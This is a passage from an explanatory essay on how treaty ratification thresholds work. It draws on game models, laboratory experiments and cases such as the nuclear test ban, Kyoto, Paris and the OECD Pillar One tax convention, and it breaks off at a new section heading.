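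Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the international climate talks and found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. They may do so because a high threshold could give them a veto they would otherwise lack, or because they want the big emitters included.

### Setting the number when nobody knows who will ratify

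Governments continue to learn during the years between the end of negotiations and the last ratification. Suppose each of the ten countries has a 10 per cent chance of discovering, after the text is final, that acting would cost it 12. Such a country will never ratify, and the others should not want it to, because its action is worth only 10 to all of them together.

The remaining countries must decide without knowing how many others will ratify. A country that ratifies gains the whole benefit of the treaty if its ratification is decisive, but gives up 2.5 that it could have kept if enough others ratify without it. The table shows what a willing country can expect if all the other willing countries ratify.

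| Threshold | Chance of being decisive | Gain if decisive | Chance of being unnecessary | Loss if unnecessary | Expected gain from ratifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 6.5 | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 39% | 5.5 | 39% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 17% | 4.5 | 77% | 2.5 | −1.2 |

With a threshold of ten, every willing country ratifies, but the treaty takes effect only 35 per cent of the time. With a threshold of nine, willing countries still ratify and the treaty takes effect 74 per cent of the time, which doubles the ten countries' combined expected benefit. With a threshold of eight, a willing country does better to stay out and hope that enough others ratify. The best threshold is therefore nine, the lowest that still gives willing countries a reason to ratify.

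Kohnz proves a general version of this. When some countries may have costs so high that they should not take part, the best quota is the smallest that still brings in the willing ones. When even the reluctant countries ought to act, because their cost is less than the benefit to everyone, the best quota in her model is 100 per cent. Real ratifications are public and spread over years, and this timing also matters. When countries ratify one after another rather than all at once, later countries can see that the treaty will take effect without them, and in the case with very reluctant countries, Kohnz finds that this leaves countries worse off overall.

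Kohnz's model has only two kinds of country. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), who studied the same trade-off for a greenhouse-gas treaty in *Creating a Good Atmosphere*, let costs vary continuously and used simulations to look for the best ratification level. They found that having many countries may improve the prospects for a treaty. The best level, as a share of all countries, depended on how benefits were spread among them but changed little with the number of countries. In Kohnz's model, by contrast, the best share falls as the number of countries grows. She traces such differences to the way each model describes the countries, so negotiators could not simply copy a percentage from either one. The models are more useful for identifying what to ask: how likely is an outright refusal, and would the treaty be worth having without the countries that refuse?

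### A deterrent or a signal to start

In the game with a threshold of seven, no eighth country wants to join. But the IPCC points out that real treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum, so the minimum can't be what brought in the countries that joined after it was met. It suggests that the minimum-participation clause may serve more to coordinate countries than to deter free-riders.

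A coordinating clause is meant only to remove the risk of acting with too few others. In the ten-country game, a threshold of four does this. Members threaten to stand idle only if fewer than four join, and in that case they would want to stand idle anyway. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) likewise describes participation rules as a response to uncertainty about other states' willingness to cooperate.

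In what Barrett and Dannenberg call a tipping game, coordination alone is enough to get every player to supply the good, because each player wants to supply it once a critical number of others do. A technical standard is a familiar example, since few firms want to be first to adopt it but none wants to be left out once most have. An agreement with its threshold at the tipping point would then bring in many more parties than the threshold requires.

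The IPCC's observation also has a less encouraging explanation. Negotiators who want their treaty to take effect may choose a low threshold and terms that require little of members. Many countries will then join even if the treaty gives them no reason to stop free-riding. Membership far above the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold has overcome free-riding.

### Assurance contracts

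Fundraisers use a private version of the same device, called an assurance contract, in which people pledge money towards a project and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding sites that charge supporters only when a campaign meets its goal work this way. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that a simple refund rule can get a good funded whenever it is worth its cost, if people know how much each of them values the good and don't settle on implausible strategies.

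A threshold treaty resembles such a contract, since a country that ratifies owes nothing if too few others do. But the fundraiser's threat to do nothing if pledges fall short is more credible. If a bridge costs a million and donors pledge only 900,000, the bridge can't be built. In the pollution game, nine tenths of the effort produces nine tenths of the benefit, so the threshold exists only in the treaty's text, which the parties can change.

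Even with refunds, someone who expects the campaign to fail has no reason to pledge, and if everyone expects failure, it fails. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying the people who pledged if the campaign misses its target. An entrepreneur would put up the money for these payments and earn a profit if the project succeeds.

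Suppose a fund promises 0.5 to every country that ratifies if the ten-country treaty fails to reach its threshold of ten.

| What the other nine do | Payoff from ratifying | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All ratify | 6.5 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 0.5 | 0 |

Each country now does strictly better by ratifying, whatever the others do, so all ten ratify and the fund pays nothing. With a threshold of seven, the payment makes ratifying worthwhile when few others have ratified, so it is no longer possible that every country stays out, but an eighth country still does better outside.

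The 0 in the right-hand column again depends on nobody acting if the treaty fails. If the other nine would act anyway, the refuser gets 9, and a payment of 0.5 to the others doesn't change that. Tabarrok's contract removes the fear that others won't join, but not the temptation to stay out while they do.

It may also attract insincere ratifications. A country whose cost is 12 would lose 2 if all ten acted, but it could still expect to gain from ratifying if it thought the treaty's chance of failing was above 80 per cent. Someone also has to provide the fund. The most it could owe here is 4.5, which is small compared with the 65 at stake, but a donor would have to pay it precisely when the effort had achieved nothing.

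### What people do in the laboratory

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people refuse to go ahead without the free-riders. The experiment took place in Amsterdam, with groups of four that stayed together for twenty rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common account. Each point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other.

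Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation whose members each had to contribute all 20 of their points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form the organisation, which required all of them to agree. The members split its cost of 2 points. Anyone who hadn't volunteered could keep their points and still collect from the account. No rule set a threshold, so the volunteers could go ahead without the others, as the nine countries could.

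| Return per point | Volunteers | A member gets | An outsider who keeps everything gets | How often the volunteers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | (nobody outside) | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | (nobody outside) | 91% |

If nobody contributed, everyone would finish with 20 points. Three volunteers therefore stood to gain by going ahead in both versions, and theory based on self-interest predicts that they would, but most of the time they didn't. Of the organisations that did form, 83 per cent included all four players at the lower return and 68 per cent at the higher one. This seems to have been deliberate, since volunteers said, on average, that the chance of all four volunteering was more than 60 per cent.

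Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of inequality. In the model they use, a player subtracts from their own points some fraction of the average amount by which the others are ahead. At the lower return, a fraction of about 0.48 is enough for a volunteer to reject an organisation of three. At the higher return, rejecting means giving up more points, so the fraction has to be more than four times as large. Volunteers agreed more often at the higher return, as the model predicts.

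Refusing also meant giving up less than the organisation's full benefit, because players contributed even without one. At the lower return, they contributed an average of 4.2 points each, which left them with about 22.5 points. Three volunteers who refused to go ahead therefore gave up less than one point each, if those rounds were typical. At the higher return, they gave up closer to five points each. Because the groups stayed together, refusing could also persuade the outsider to volunteer next time. In the last five rounds at the lower return, groups in which all four players volunteered formed the organisation 94 per cent of the time.

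Overall, being able to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

McEvoy and colleagues gave their players an explicit threshold. Groups of six voted on how many members a coalition needed, with the most popular number winning, and then decided one by one whether to join while watching what the others did. Everyone started with 10 points. A member gave up 10, and each member's contribution paid everyone 4.5 on average. (Half the groups had equal returns. In the rest, three players got 5 and three got 4, which made little difference.)

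In one version every contribution counted, so the best coalition included all six players, who got 27 each. In the other, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the best coalition had only three members. They got 13.5 each, while the three outsiders got 23.5 each.

| | Six members best | Three members best |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
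| Rounds in which that coalition then formed | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The gap in earnings is wider than it appears in the last row. A group that did nothing would earn 37 per cent of the maximum in the first version and 54 per cent in the second. Above that baseline, the groups captured about four fifths of the possible gain when everyone had to join and about a third when three were enough.

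In the second version, players who would have gained 3.5 points by joining often refused, although they could see that refusing would stop the coalition from forming. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player responsible had voted for the threshold of three. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that these players wanted a coalition of three as long as they weren't in it. Groups also chose a threshold of six in 31 rounds of this version, even though the last three members' contributions were wasted.

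These players were not blocking coalitions only to influence their groupmates' later choices. The three economists later ran a version in which no group met twice, and players still often blocked profitable coalitions that left room for free-riders.

In McEvoy's experiment, the software enforced the threshold by preventing anyone from contributing if too few players joined. The threshold of six, which required unanimity, succeeded almost every time. This shows that requiring unanimity works when the threat to do nothing is certain to be carried out. Kosfeld's volunteers had to carry out the threat themselves, and they mostly did, which is stronger evidence that the threat is credible.

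Other experiments study what a coalition demands of its members separately from its size. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players join a coalition that obliges members to do everything that would benefit the membership as a whole. In *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, more players joined when the members themselves set the commitment through a minimum contribution rule. But these voluntary coalitions produced less cooperation than an arrangement that forced everyone to take part, because players accepted weaker commitments to get more members.

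In an experiment that McEvoy (2008) ran with other economists, coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. The group provided less of the public good as a result, partly because a stable coalition needed more members. Requiring every player to join before the coalition could form raised provision significantly.

### From players to governments

These groups had four or six members, and the players' payoffs were identical or nearly so. McEvoy and colleagues had three groups in each of their four treatments, so their 240 rounds come from only twelve groups, whose members influenced one another. Kosfeld and colleagues had eleven groups in each of their two main treatments. The results are consistent enough to take seriously, but we can infer little from them about a treaty among 150 countries of very different sizes.

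The stakes were also small. Kosfeld's players earned about €24 on average for two hours, and a refusal cost them a few cents. A government that rejected a useful treaty because a neighbour had stayed out might expose its own citizens to floods or disease, so officials have reasons to be less spiteful than a player who has just seen another player get 44 points to their 23. But officials answer to voters and industries that may resent free-riders just as much and won't suffer all the harm from a refusal. An experiment with individual players can't show which influence is stronger.

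The experiments also omit most of what happens between negotiation and entry into force. Players did not have to persuade a legislature, and coalition members usually could not cheat. Members had no other dealings with outsiders through which to reward or punish them. Most importantly, the round ended when a coalition failed, whereas governments can negotiate a new text with a lower threshold.

The Kyoto Protocol gives some idea of how governments respond to a large free-rider. Kosfeld and colleagues recall that when the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think the protocol would succeed without it. Five years later, a Dutch government advisory council cited the absence of large countries such as the United States as a reason not to stick too tightly to the Kyoto criteria. Australia stayed out until 2007, but the Netherlands remained a party and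 the protocol took effect without the United States.

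## Choosing whose ratification counts

In the ten-country game, any seven ratifications work as well as any other seven, because the countries are identical. Real states differ in how much they pollute, fish or arm. A ban on nuclear tests would achieve little if a hundred states without nuclear weapons ratified it and the nuclear powers did not. Negotiators therefore have to decide whose ratification counts, and they have mostly chosen among four requirements: every signatory, a list of named states, a minimum number of states, or a minimum number combined with a minimum share of the regulated activity.

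| Treaty | What brings it into force | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty on submarines and gas | All five signatories | February 1922 | Never |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 parties | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
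| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, with 55% of global greenhouse-gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Pillar One tax convention | 30 jurisdictions, with 600 of 999 points | October 2023 | Not yet |

### Every signatory

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington on submarines and poison gas. It required submarine crews to put the people aboard a merchant ship in safety before destroying the ship, prohibited the use of submarines against commerce altogether, and banned gas as a weapon. Under Article VI, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6*, the treaty would take effect once all five had deposited their ratifications.

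Four of them ratified, including Britain in August 1922, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty concerning the Protection of neutrals and non-combatants in naval warfare*, and the United States in June 1923, when its president ratified. Time reported that the French government asked its Chamber of Deputies for the power to ratify, but France never ratified. The British prime minister told a questioner that there was "no hope" for the submarine article, according to Hansard (1930), the record of British parliamentary debates.

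France objected to the submarine clauses. According to a note in lagen.nu's *Washington Treaty on Submarines and Noxious Gases, 1922*, the treaty failed because of doubts about those clauses, and French naval opinion regarded the submarine as the weapon of the weaker fleet. The gas clause failed with them. In 1925 governments put corresponding wording into the Geneva Protocol, which France was the first to ratify. The protocol bound each state towards the others that had ratified from the day it deposited its own ratification, so no state had to wait for a fifth power. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 revived the submarine rules.

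The other four could have applied the 1922 rules among themselves, but they didn't. This is a small piece of evidence that willing parties sometimes do nothing when one refuses. Their reasons were probably strategic, since a promise that left out the French submarine fleet was worth little to Britain.

A treaty that needs ratification by all five powers can still take effect. On the day they signed the submarine treaty, the same five also signed a treaty limiting their battleships, which likewise required every ratification. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* shows that it came into force in August 1923, after France had ratified with a reservation. The submarine treaty had the added problem of covering two subjects, so an objection to one could block both.

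### Named states: the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Other states' ratifications do not affect the date. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) reproduces the text.

Governments negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. Diallo recounts the two-year dispute over the condition. Britain, France, Russia and China insisted on ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers and by India, Pakistan and Israel, the three "threshold" states thought capable of building weapons. The Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, warned that a treaty without the key players could become "a caricature of itself". Japan and Australia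 wanted to require a set number of ratifications without naming states, because naming a state would give it a veto. The United States wanted to require ratification by all the nuclear powers, but let the states that had ratified waive the condition later. The other four nuclear powers rejected the waiver.

In June 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a formula that named nobody in particular. It covered every state that belonged to the conference on 18 June 1996, had taken part in that year's session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of power or research reactors. The conference had admitted 23 new members the day before, Israel and North Korea among them. The formula therefore caught all eight states that the nuclear powers cared about without accusing any of them of wanting a bomb. It also gave a veto to Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru, which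 had research reactors and no weapons programme. (All three have ratified.)

India objected both to the treaty and to its own place on the list. It wanted the existing nuclear powers to promise disarmament in return for India giving up its nuclear option, and they would not. It also proposed replacing the list with a requirement for 65 ratifications, the number used in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* presents this as a sign of Indian flexibility. The rule was certainly reasonable, but India gave up nothing by proposing it, since a state that doesn't mean to join is better off if the others can start without it and stop pressing it.

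India then blocked consensus in Geneva, and the conference's talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an organisation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, describes this outcome as unusual for a disarmament treaty. Belgium submitted the blocked draft as its own, and Australia took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three.

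That manoeuvre removed the best argument for the list. Britain had defended basing the list on conference membership by arguing that states which had all agreed to a text could reasonably be expected to ratify it. India had not agreed to the text, yet its name stayed in the annex. The Assembly could adopt the treaty over India's objection, but it could not make India ratify it. The scholar George Perkovich, quoted by Diallo, had said beforehand that it was hard to see any benefit in requiring India's accession once its signature looked unlikely. India told the Assembly that it would never sign, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons.

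### The arithmetic of 44 vetoes

If each of the 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only about 10 per cent of the time. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the treaty would take effect 93 per cent of the time. For all 44 to have an even chance of ratifying, each state's chance would have to be more than 98 per cent.

The real list was worse than this suggests, because most of the 44 states were close to certain to ratify and a handful were close to certain not to. If 43 states are sure to ratify and the last has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the average chance of ratification is almost 98 per cent, but the treaty's chance of taking effect is only 5 per cent. Negotiators choosing a list would do better to consider its least willing member than its overall support.

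The states' decisions depend on one another. Some governments ratify because others have, which makes entry into force more likely, while others wait for each other. Pakistan has long tied its decision to India's, and Egypt has linked its own to Israel's position on nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued during the Obama administration that ratification by the United States could spur others to follow, but that China and India had no excuse for waiting. Diallo reports that all the remaining states on the list had declared they would ratify once the United States did. That is hard to believe of India, which objected to the bargain itself, and a state risks little by making such a declaration while the United States has not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999.

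More states have ratified the CTBT, but the treaty is no closer to taking effect. At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required had not, according to the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations. By July 2026 Tonga had become the 179th state to ratify, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) still counts nine missing ratifications. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

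The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia signed and ratified, but has revoked its ratification.

### Russia takes its ratification back

Russia ratified in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, though it remains a signatory. The official reason, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), was to put Russia on the same footing as the United States, where the first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification. Russia had been bound to little while it waited, so it gave up little by withdrawing. The episode shows that when a condition stays unmet for decades, states that ratified early receive nothing in return and can change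 their minds.

The Vienna Convention's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect offers limited protection, because it applies only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government could plausibly say that the delay has been undue.

The annex listing the states that must ratify can be changed only once all of them have done so, because Article VII allows amendments only after the treaty has entered into force. Diallo describes the regular conferences under Article XIV as a safeguard against hostage-taking, but the article only lets the states that have ratified meet and decide, by consensus, on measures to speed up ratification by the others. They cannot waive the requirement for any state, though a waiver that the United States proposed in the 1990s would have given them that decision. Johnson, who followed the talks from Geneva, calls Article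 XIV the treaty's "Achilles heel". Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, reported on the fourteenth Article XIV conference, in September 2025.

### What the test ban does without being in force

A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. By July 2026, the organisation had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities. When North Korea tested a small nuclear device in 2006, the network was 60 per cent complete, and 20 stations detected the explosion.

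Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview, that the network can now detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb and half the 1,000 tonnes its designers aimed for. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and has kept running them and sending their data to Vienna since it revoked its ratification.

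On-site inspections are the main thing the treaty cannot provide until it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising one in Namibia when Floyd spoke. The treaty bans explosions of any size, and Floyd accepts that sensors will never detect those near zero. No inspector can yet visit a site to check the claims in the current dispute between the nuclear powers. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, while IPPNW writes that all the signatories are complying with the treaty.

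Most of the restraint on nuclear testing has come from national moratoria, under which each nuclear power simply declares that it will not test. Kommersant counts about 2,000 tests before the treaty and little more than ten since. The treaty can't explain the whole drop, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. France and China both stopped in 1996, the year of the signing. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed, carried out the later tests.

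The moratoria are themselves conditional. When Russia revoked its ratification, it said that it would not test as long as the United States did not. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with its rivals. Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026) reports that a Russian envoy repeated a year later that Moscow would answer any test with "proportionate" measures. Each side has thus set its own condition for resuming tests, and a false accusation could lead it to resume as easily as a true one. The monitoring network also needs money from the states that support it, and the Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) says that funding problems threaten its work.

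### A simple count

The High Seas Treaty, adopted in June 2023, governs the waters beyond national jurisdiction, which make up about two thirds of the ocean. It provides for protected areas and environmental assessments of new activities there. Article 68 brings it into force 120 days after the sixtieth ratification, no matter which states ratify. Palau, with about 18,000 people, was the first to ratify, and its ratification counted as much toward the sixty as China's would have.

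The sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025. The United States, China, Japan and Russia were not among the first sixty. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. By then more than 80 states had ratified, including China and Japan, which had both joined after the start date was fixed.

Something similar had happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification in October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997. The US Senate, where the convention had been stuck, approved it five days before that date, and the United States and China both deposited their ratifications on 25 April. The date forced a decision, though governments also had other reasons to join, since outsiders faced some trade restrictions and would have had no part in running the new inspectorate. When a treaty needs only a certain number of ratifications,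 a reluctant government decides whether to join a treaty that is going ahead anyway. If the treaty instead needs ratification by every state on a list, any of those states can keep it from taking effect by putting off its decision indefinitely.

The drawback is that the treaty may start without the states that matter most. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, also required 60 ratifications. The industrialised countries disliked its rules on mining the deep seabed, and nearly all of the first 60 parties were developing countries. The 60th ratified in November 1993, which meant the convention would take effect a year later, without most of the states able to mine the seabed or pay for the new institutions. In July 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, largely to suit the industrialised countries, and many of those countries then joined, though the United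 States still has not. The approaching date put pressure on both sides, but the early parties gave up more.

A simple count therefore suits a treaty that does some good with any sixty members. It is riskier for a treaty that imposes costs on its members' industries while their largest competitors stay out.

### A count plus a share

As well as a minimum number of ratifications, negotiators can require that the ratifying countries account for a minimum share of the activity the treaty limits. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had such a clause. The best-documented example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Its Article 25 required 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

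The United States had 36.1 per cent of those emissions, Russia 17.4 per cent, Japan 8.5 per cent and Australia 2.1 per cent. No single country could block the protocol as designed, because blocking it required more than 45 per cent. This changed when the Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001 and Australia followed the next year.

| Countries already out | Share still available | If Japan also stays out | If Russia also stays out |
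|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.5% | 82.6% |
| United States | 63.9% | 55.4% | 46.5% |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 53.3% | 44.4% |

After the United States left, Russia could keep the protocol from taking effect on its own. Japan could do so only with the help of one small country, until Australia left too and Japan could do it alone.

Japan and Russia both used their position to win concessions. The protocol let countries count towards their targets some of the carbon their forests absorbed. In July 2001 Japan won an allowance of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year from managed forests, enough to cover more than three fifths of the 6 per cent cut it had promised. Russia received 17.6 million tonnes in the same deal, asked for more, and got 33 million that November.

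Japan ratified in June 2002, a few days after the European Union. Russia waited two more years. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help speed up ratification. Russia deposited its instrument on 18 November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

The concessions Russia won for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol are easy to exaggerate. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry, so it had permits to sell and its own reason to want the protocol in force. With such a surplus, it had little use for the extra forest credits. Russia also made concessions in its trade deal with the European Union, including higher domestic gas prices, and it did not enter the World Trade Organization until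 2012. The EU may have given up little that it wouldn't have conceded anyway. Still, the other parties waited more than two years for Russia to ratify, and Russia could bargain over trade in the meantime.

The choice of base year added to Russia's leverage because the country's weight in the formula stayed at 17.4 per cent even after its emissions had fallen. A share fixed in the treaty is simple to check, but it can be out of date by the time governments ratify.

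### Why Paris was faster

Article 21 of the Paris Agreement used the same numbers as Kyoto, requiring 55 parties with at least 55 per cent of emissions, but it counted global emissions of all greenhouse gases. Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months later, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto.

Paris's lighter obligations are an obvious explanation. Kyoto set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, while under Paris each government chooses its own target. The government must submit that target, report on it and pursue domestic measures, but has no legal duty to meet it.

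Part of the difference, however, comes from the arithmetic. China had about 20 per cent of the emissions in the Paris formula and the United States about 18 per cent. If both had stayed out, the remaining 62 per cent would still have been enough to bring the agreement into force, so no government could expect concessions in return for ratifying. Many governments also wanted the agreement in force before the American election of November 2016.

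The obligations still look like the most important cause, mainly because they affected whether the United States joined. If it had ratified Kyoto along with Europe and Japan, the protocol would have met its 55 per cent requirement by June 2002 without Russia. The United States could join Paris quickly because the agreement contained no binding targets of the kind that would have needed the Senate's consent, so President Obama could accept it on his own authority. In the last hours of the conference, American negotiators had a sentence on developed countries' targets changed from "shall" to "should" to keep them non-binding.

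The Paris Agreement took effect quickly, but that did not keep every member in. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force both times because its ratification threshold applies only to entry into force.

### A share that amounts to a veto

Large companies can sell to customers in a country without having a taxable presence there. Pillar One, a plan negotiated through the OECD, would let such countries tax part of the profits of the largest and most profitable multinationals. In October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, published the convention that would put the plan into effect. The convention needs ratification by at least 30 jurisdictions that together hold at least 600 of 999 points, which are based on where the companies have their headquarters.

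The convention needs 600 points to take effect. The United States has 486 and all the other jurisdictions together have 513, so the convention cannot take effect without it. No other jurisdiction has enough points to block the convention alone. An annex lists the United States among the jurisdictions with points, and no clause expressly requires it to ratify, but the distribution of points makes its ratification as necessary as Annex 2 makes India's.

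There was a case for this, because the convention moves taxing rights over profits that are now largely taxable in the companies' home countries, and those countries have to grant relief so that the same profit isn't taxed twice. Without the United States, home to so many of the companies, the agreement would have left the central problem unsolved. But a tax treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and supporters never had a clear path to one. Governments missed their own target of signing by the end of June 2024. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States. Some countries have kept their own taxes on digital services, which the convention was supposed to replace.

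Negotiators can check for such a veto before they settle the text. They subtract the largest party's share from the total and see whether the rest still reaches the threshold, then subtract the next largest party's share as well and check again. Paris passes both tests, Kyoto passed the first but failed the second, and Pillar One fails the first. The same method would work for an AI agreement that counted shares of computing power. A failed test is no reason to reject the rule if the agreement would be pointless without the party concerned, but the others then know that entry into force depends on that party's domestic politics.

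### How negotiators choose, and what speed can show

There is little systematic evidence on these choices. Diallo coded 74 treaties by whether they needed only a certain number of ratifications or also required particular states or groups to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the stricter rule, while all six trade agreements did. Almost all the security treaties that had it dealt with nuclear weapons and testing. Diallo concludes that negotiators set stricter rules where free-riding is a greater danger. A government that abuses its own citizens does not usually make it harder for other governments to treat theirs well, so a human rights treaty can start with whoever is willing.

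The pattern makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Diallo had expected human rights treaties to have some of the strictest rules and came up with the explanation only after seeing the result. One student coded the treaties, three cases were borderline, and the economic group contained only twelve treaties. Diallo also inferred the risk of free-riding from a treaty's subject instead of measuring it.

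Comparing how quickly treaties take effect is harder still, because negotiators tend to write demanding conditions for problems on which they already expect trouble. A treaty with such a condition may be slow because of the condition, the problem or what it asks of members. Two pairs of treaties in this history show that the threshold alone did not determine the speed. Paris and Kyoto had the same two threshold figures, but Paris took less than eleven months to take effect and Kyoto took more than seven years. The two ocean treaties both needed 60 ratifications, and one took two and a half years while the other took twelve and a half.

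A better comparison applies different rules to the same treaty. Kyoto had its fifty-fifth party in May 2002, so a rule that only counted parties would have brought it into force that August, two and a half years earlier than Russia's ratification did. Paris passed 55 parties on 21 September 2016 and 55 per cent of emissions on 5 October, so the emissions requirement delayed it by only two weeks. Under India's proposal of 65 ratifications, the test ban treaty would have met its condition by about the end of 2000.

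These estimates assume that governments would have ratified on the same dates under a different rule, but some would not have, because ratifying is easy when it has no consequences. If 65 ratifications had been enough to start the test ban, Russia, which had argued for years that a treaty without all the nuclear powers was worthless, might have held back in 2000. The United States would have remained outside, and China and India might have too. Members would have gained the right to inspect one another, but not the states they most wanted to inspect.

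## Giving outsiders a reason to join

A participation threshold determines when a treaty takes effect, but it gives countries still outside at that point no reason to join. In the ten-country game, those countries are better off staying out. Negotiators of several large agreements therefore also penalised outsiders, paid countries to join, or did both.

### Penalties and payments in the ten-country game

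With seven members, an outsider gets 7 and would get 4.5 by joining. A penalty for staying out or a payment for joining therefore brings in the eighth country if it is worth more than 2.5. The gap is the same for every country, from the first to join to the tenth.

But a penalty usually grows as more members join, because the members impose it. A country that loses one export market can sell in others, but it has few left after losing nine. Suppose each member takes 0.4 from each outsider, for instance by taxing its exports.

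| Members so far | Penalty on an outsider | Outsider's payoff after the penalty | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

The first country to act faces no penalty for holding back, since there are no members to impose one. With six members, the penalty is still slightly too small to persuade an outsider to join. With seven or more, it is large enough, and it grows with each country that joins. The first countries to join therefore need some other reason to do so.

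A threshold of seven can give outsiders a reason to join. Countries that ratify early give up nothing while they wait, and once the seventh ratification brings the treaty into force, the other three do better by joining too. No country gains by waiting for others to fill the seven places. The penalty depends on the members going ahead, which they want to do anyway, whereas a threshold without penalties depends on a doubtful threat that the members will stop acting if one country refuses.

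Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, and a member that quietly keeps trading with an outsider can pick up the business that others have given up. If penalising an outsider lowers each member's payoff by 0.1, seven members facing three outsiders lose 0.3 each. That is much less than the 3 each would gain if all three joined, and the loss ends once they do.

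A payment, by contrast, costs the most when it succeeds. The members can afford it, since nine members paying 0.3 each could offer the tenth country 2.7, and each would still end up with 6.2 instead of 5.5. The tenth country would then get 9.2, however, and the nine that joined without being asked twice would each have done better by waiting for an offer. A payment needs some rule that stops it from rewarding delay. (The inducement need not be money or tariffs. Some proposals for AI agreements would use access to advanced chips or to members' markets.)

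### Buying out the sealers

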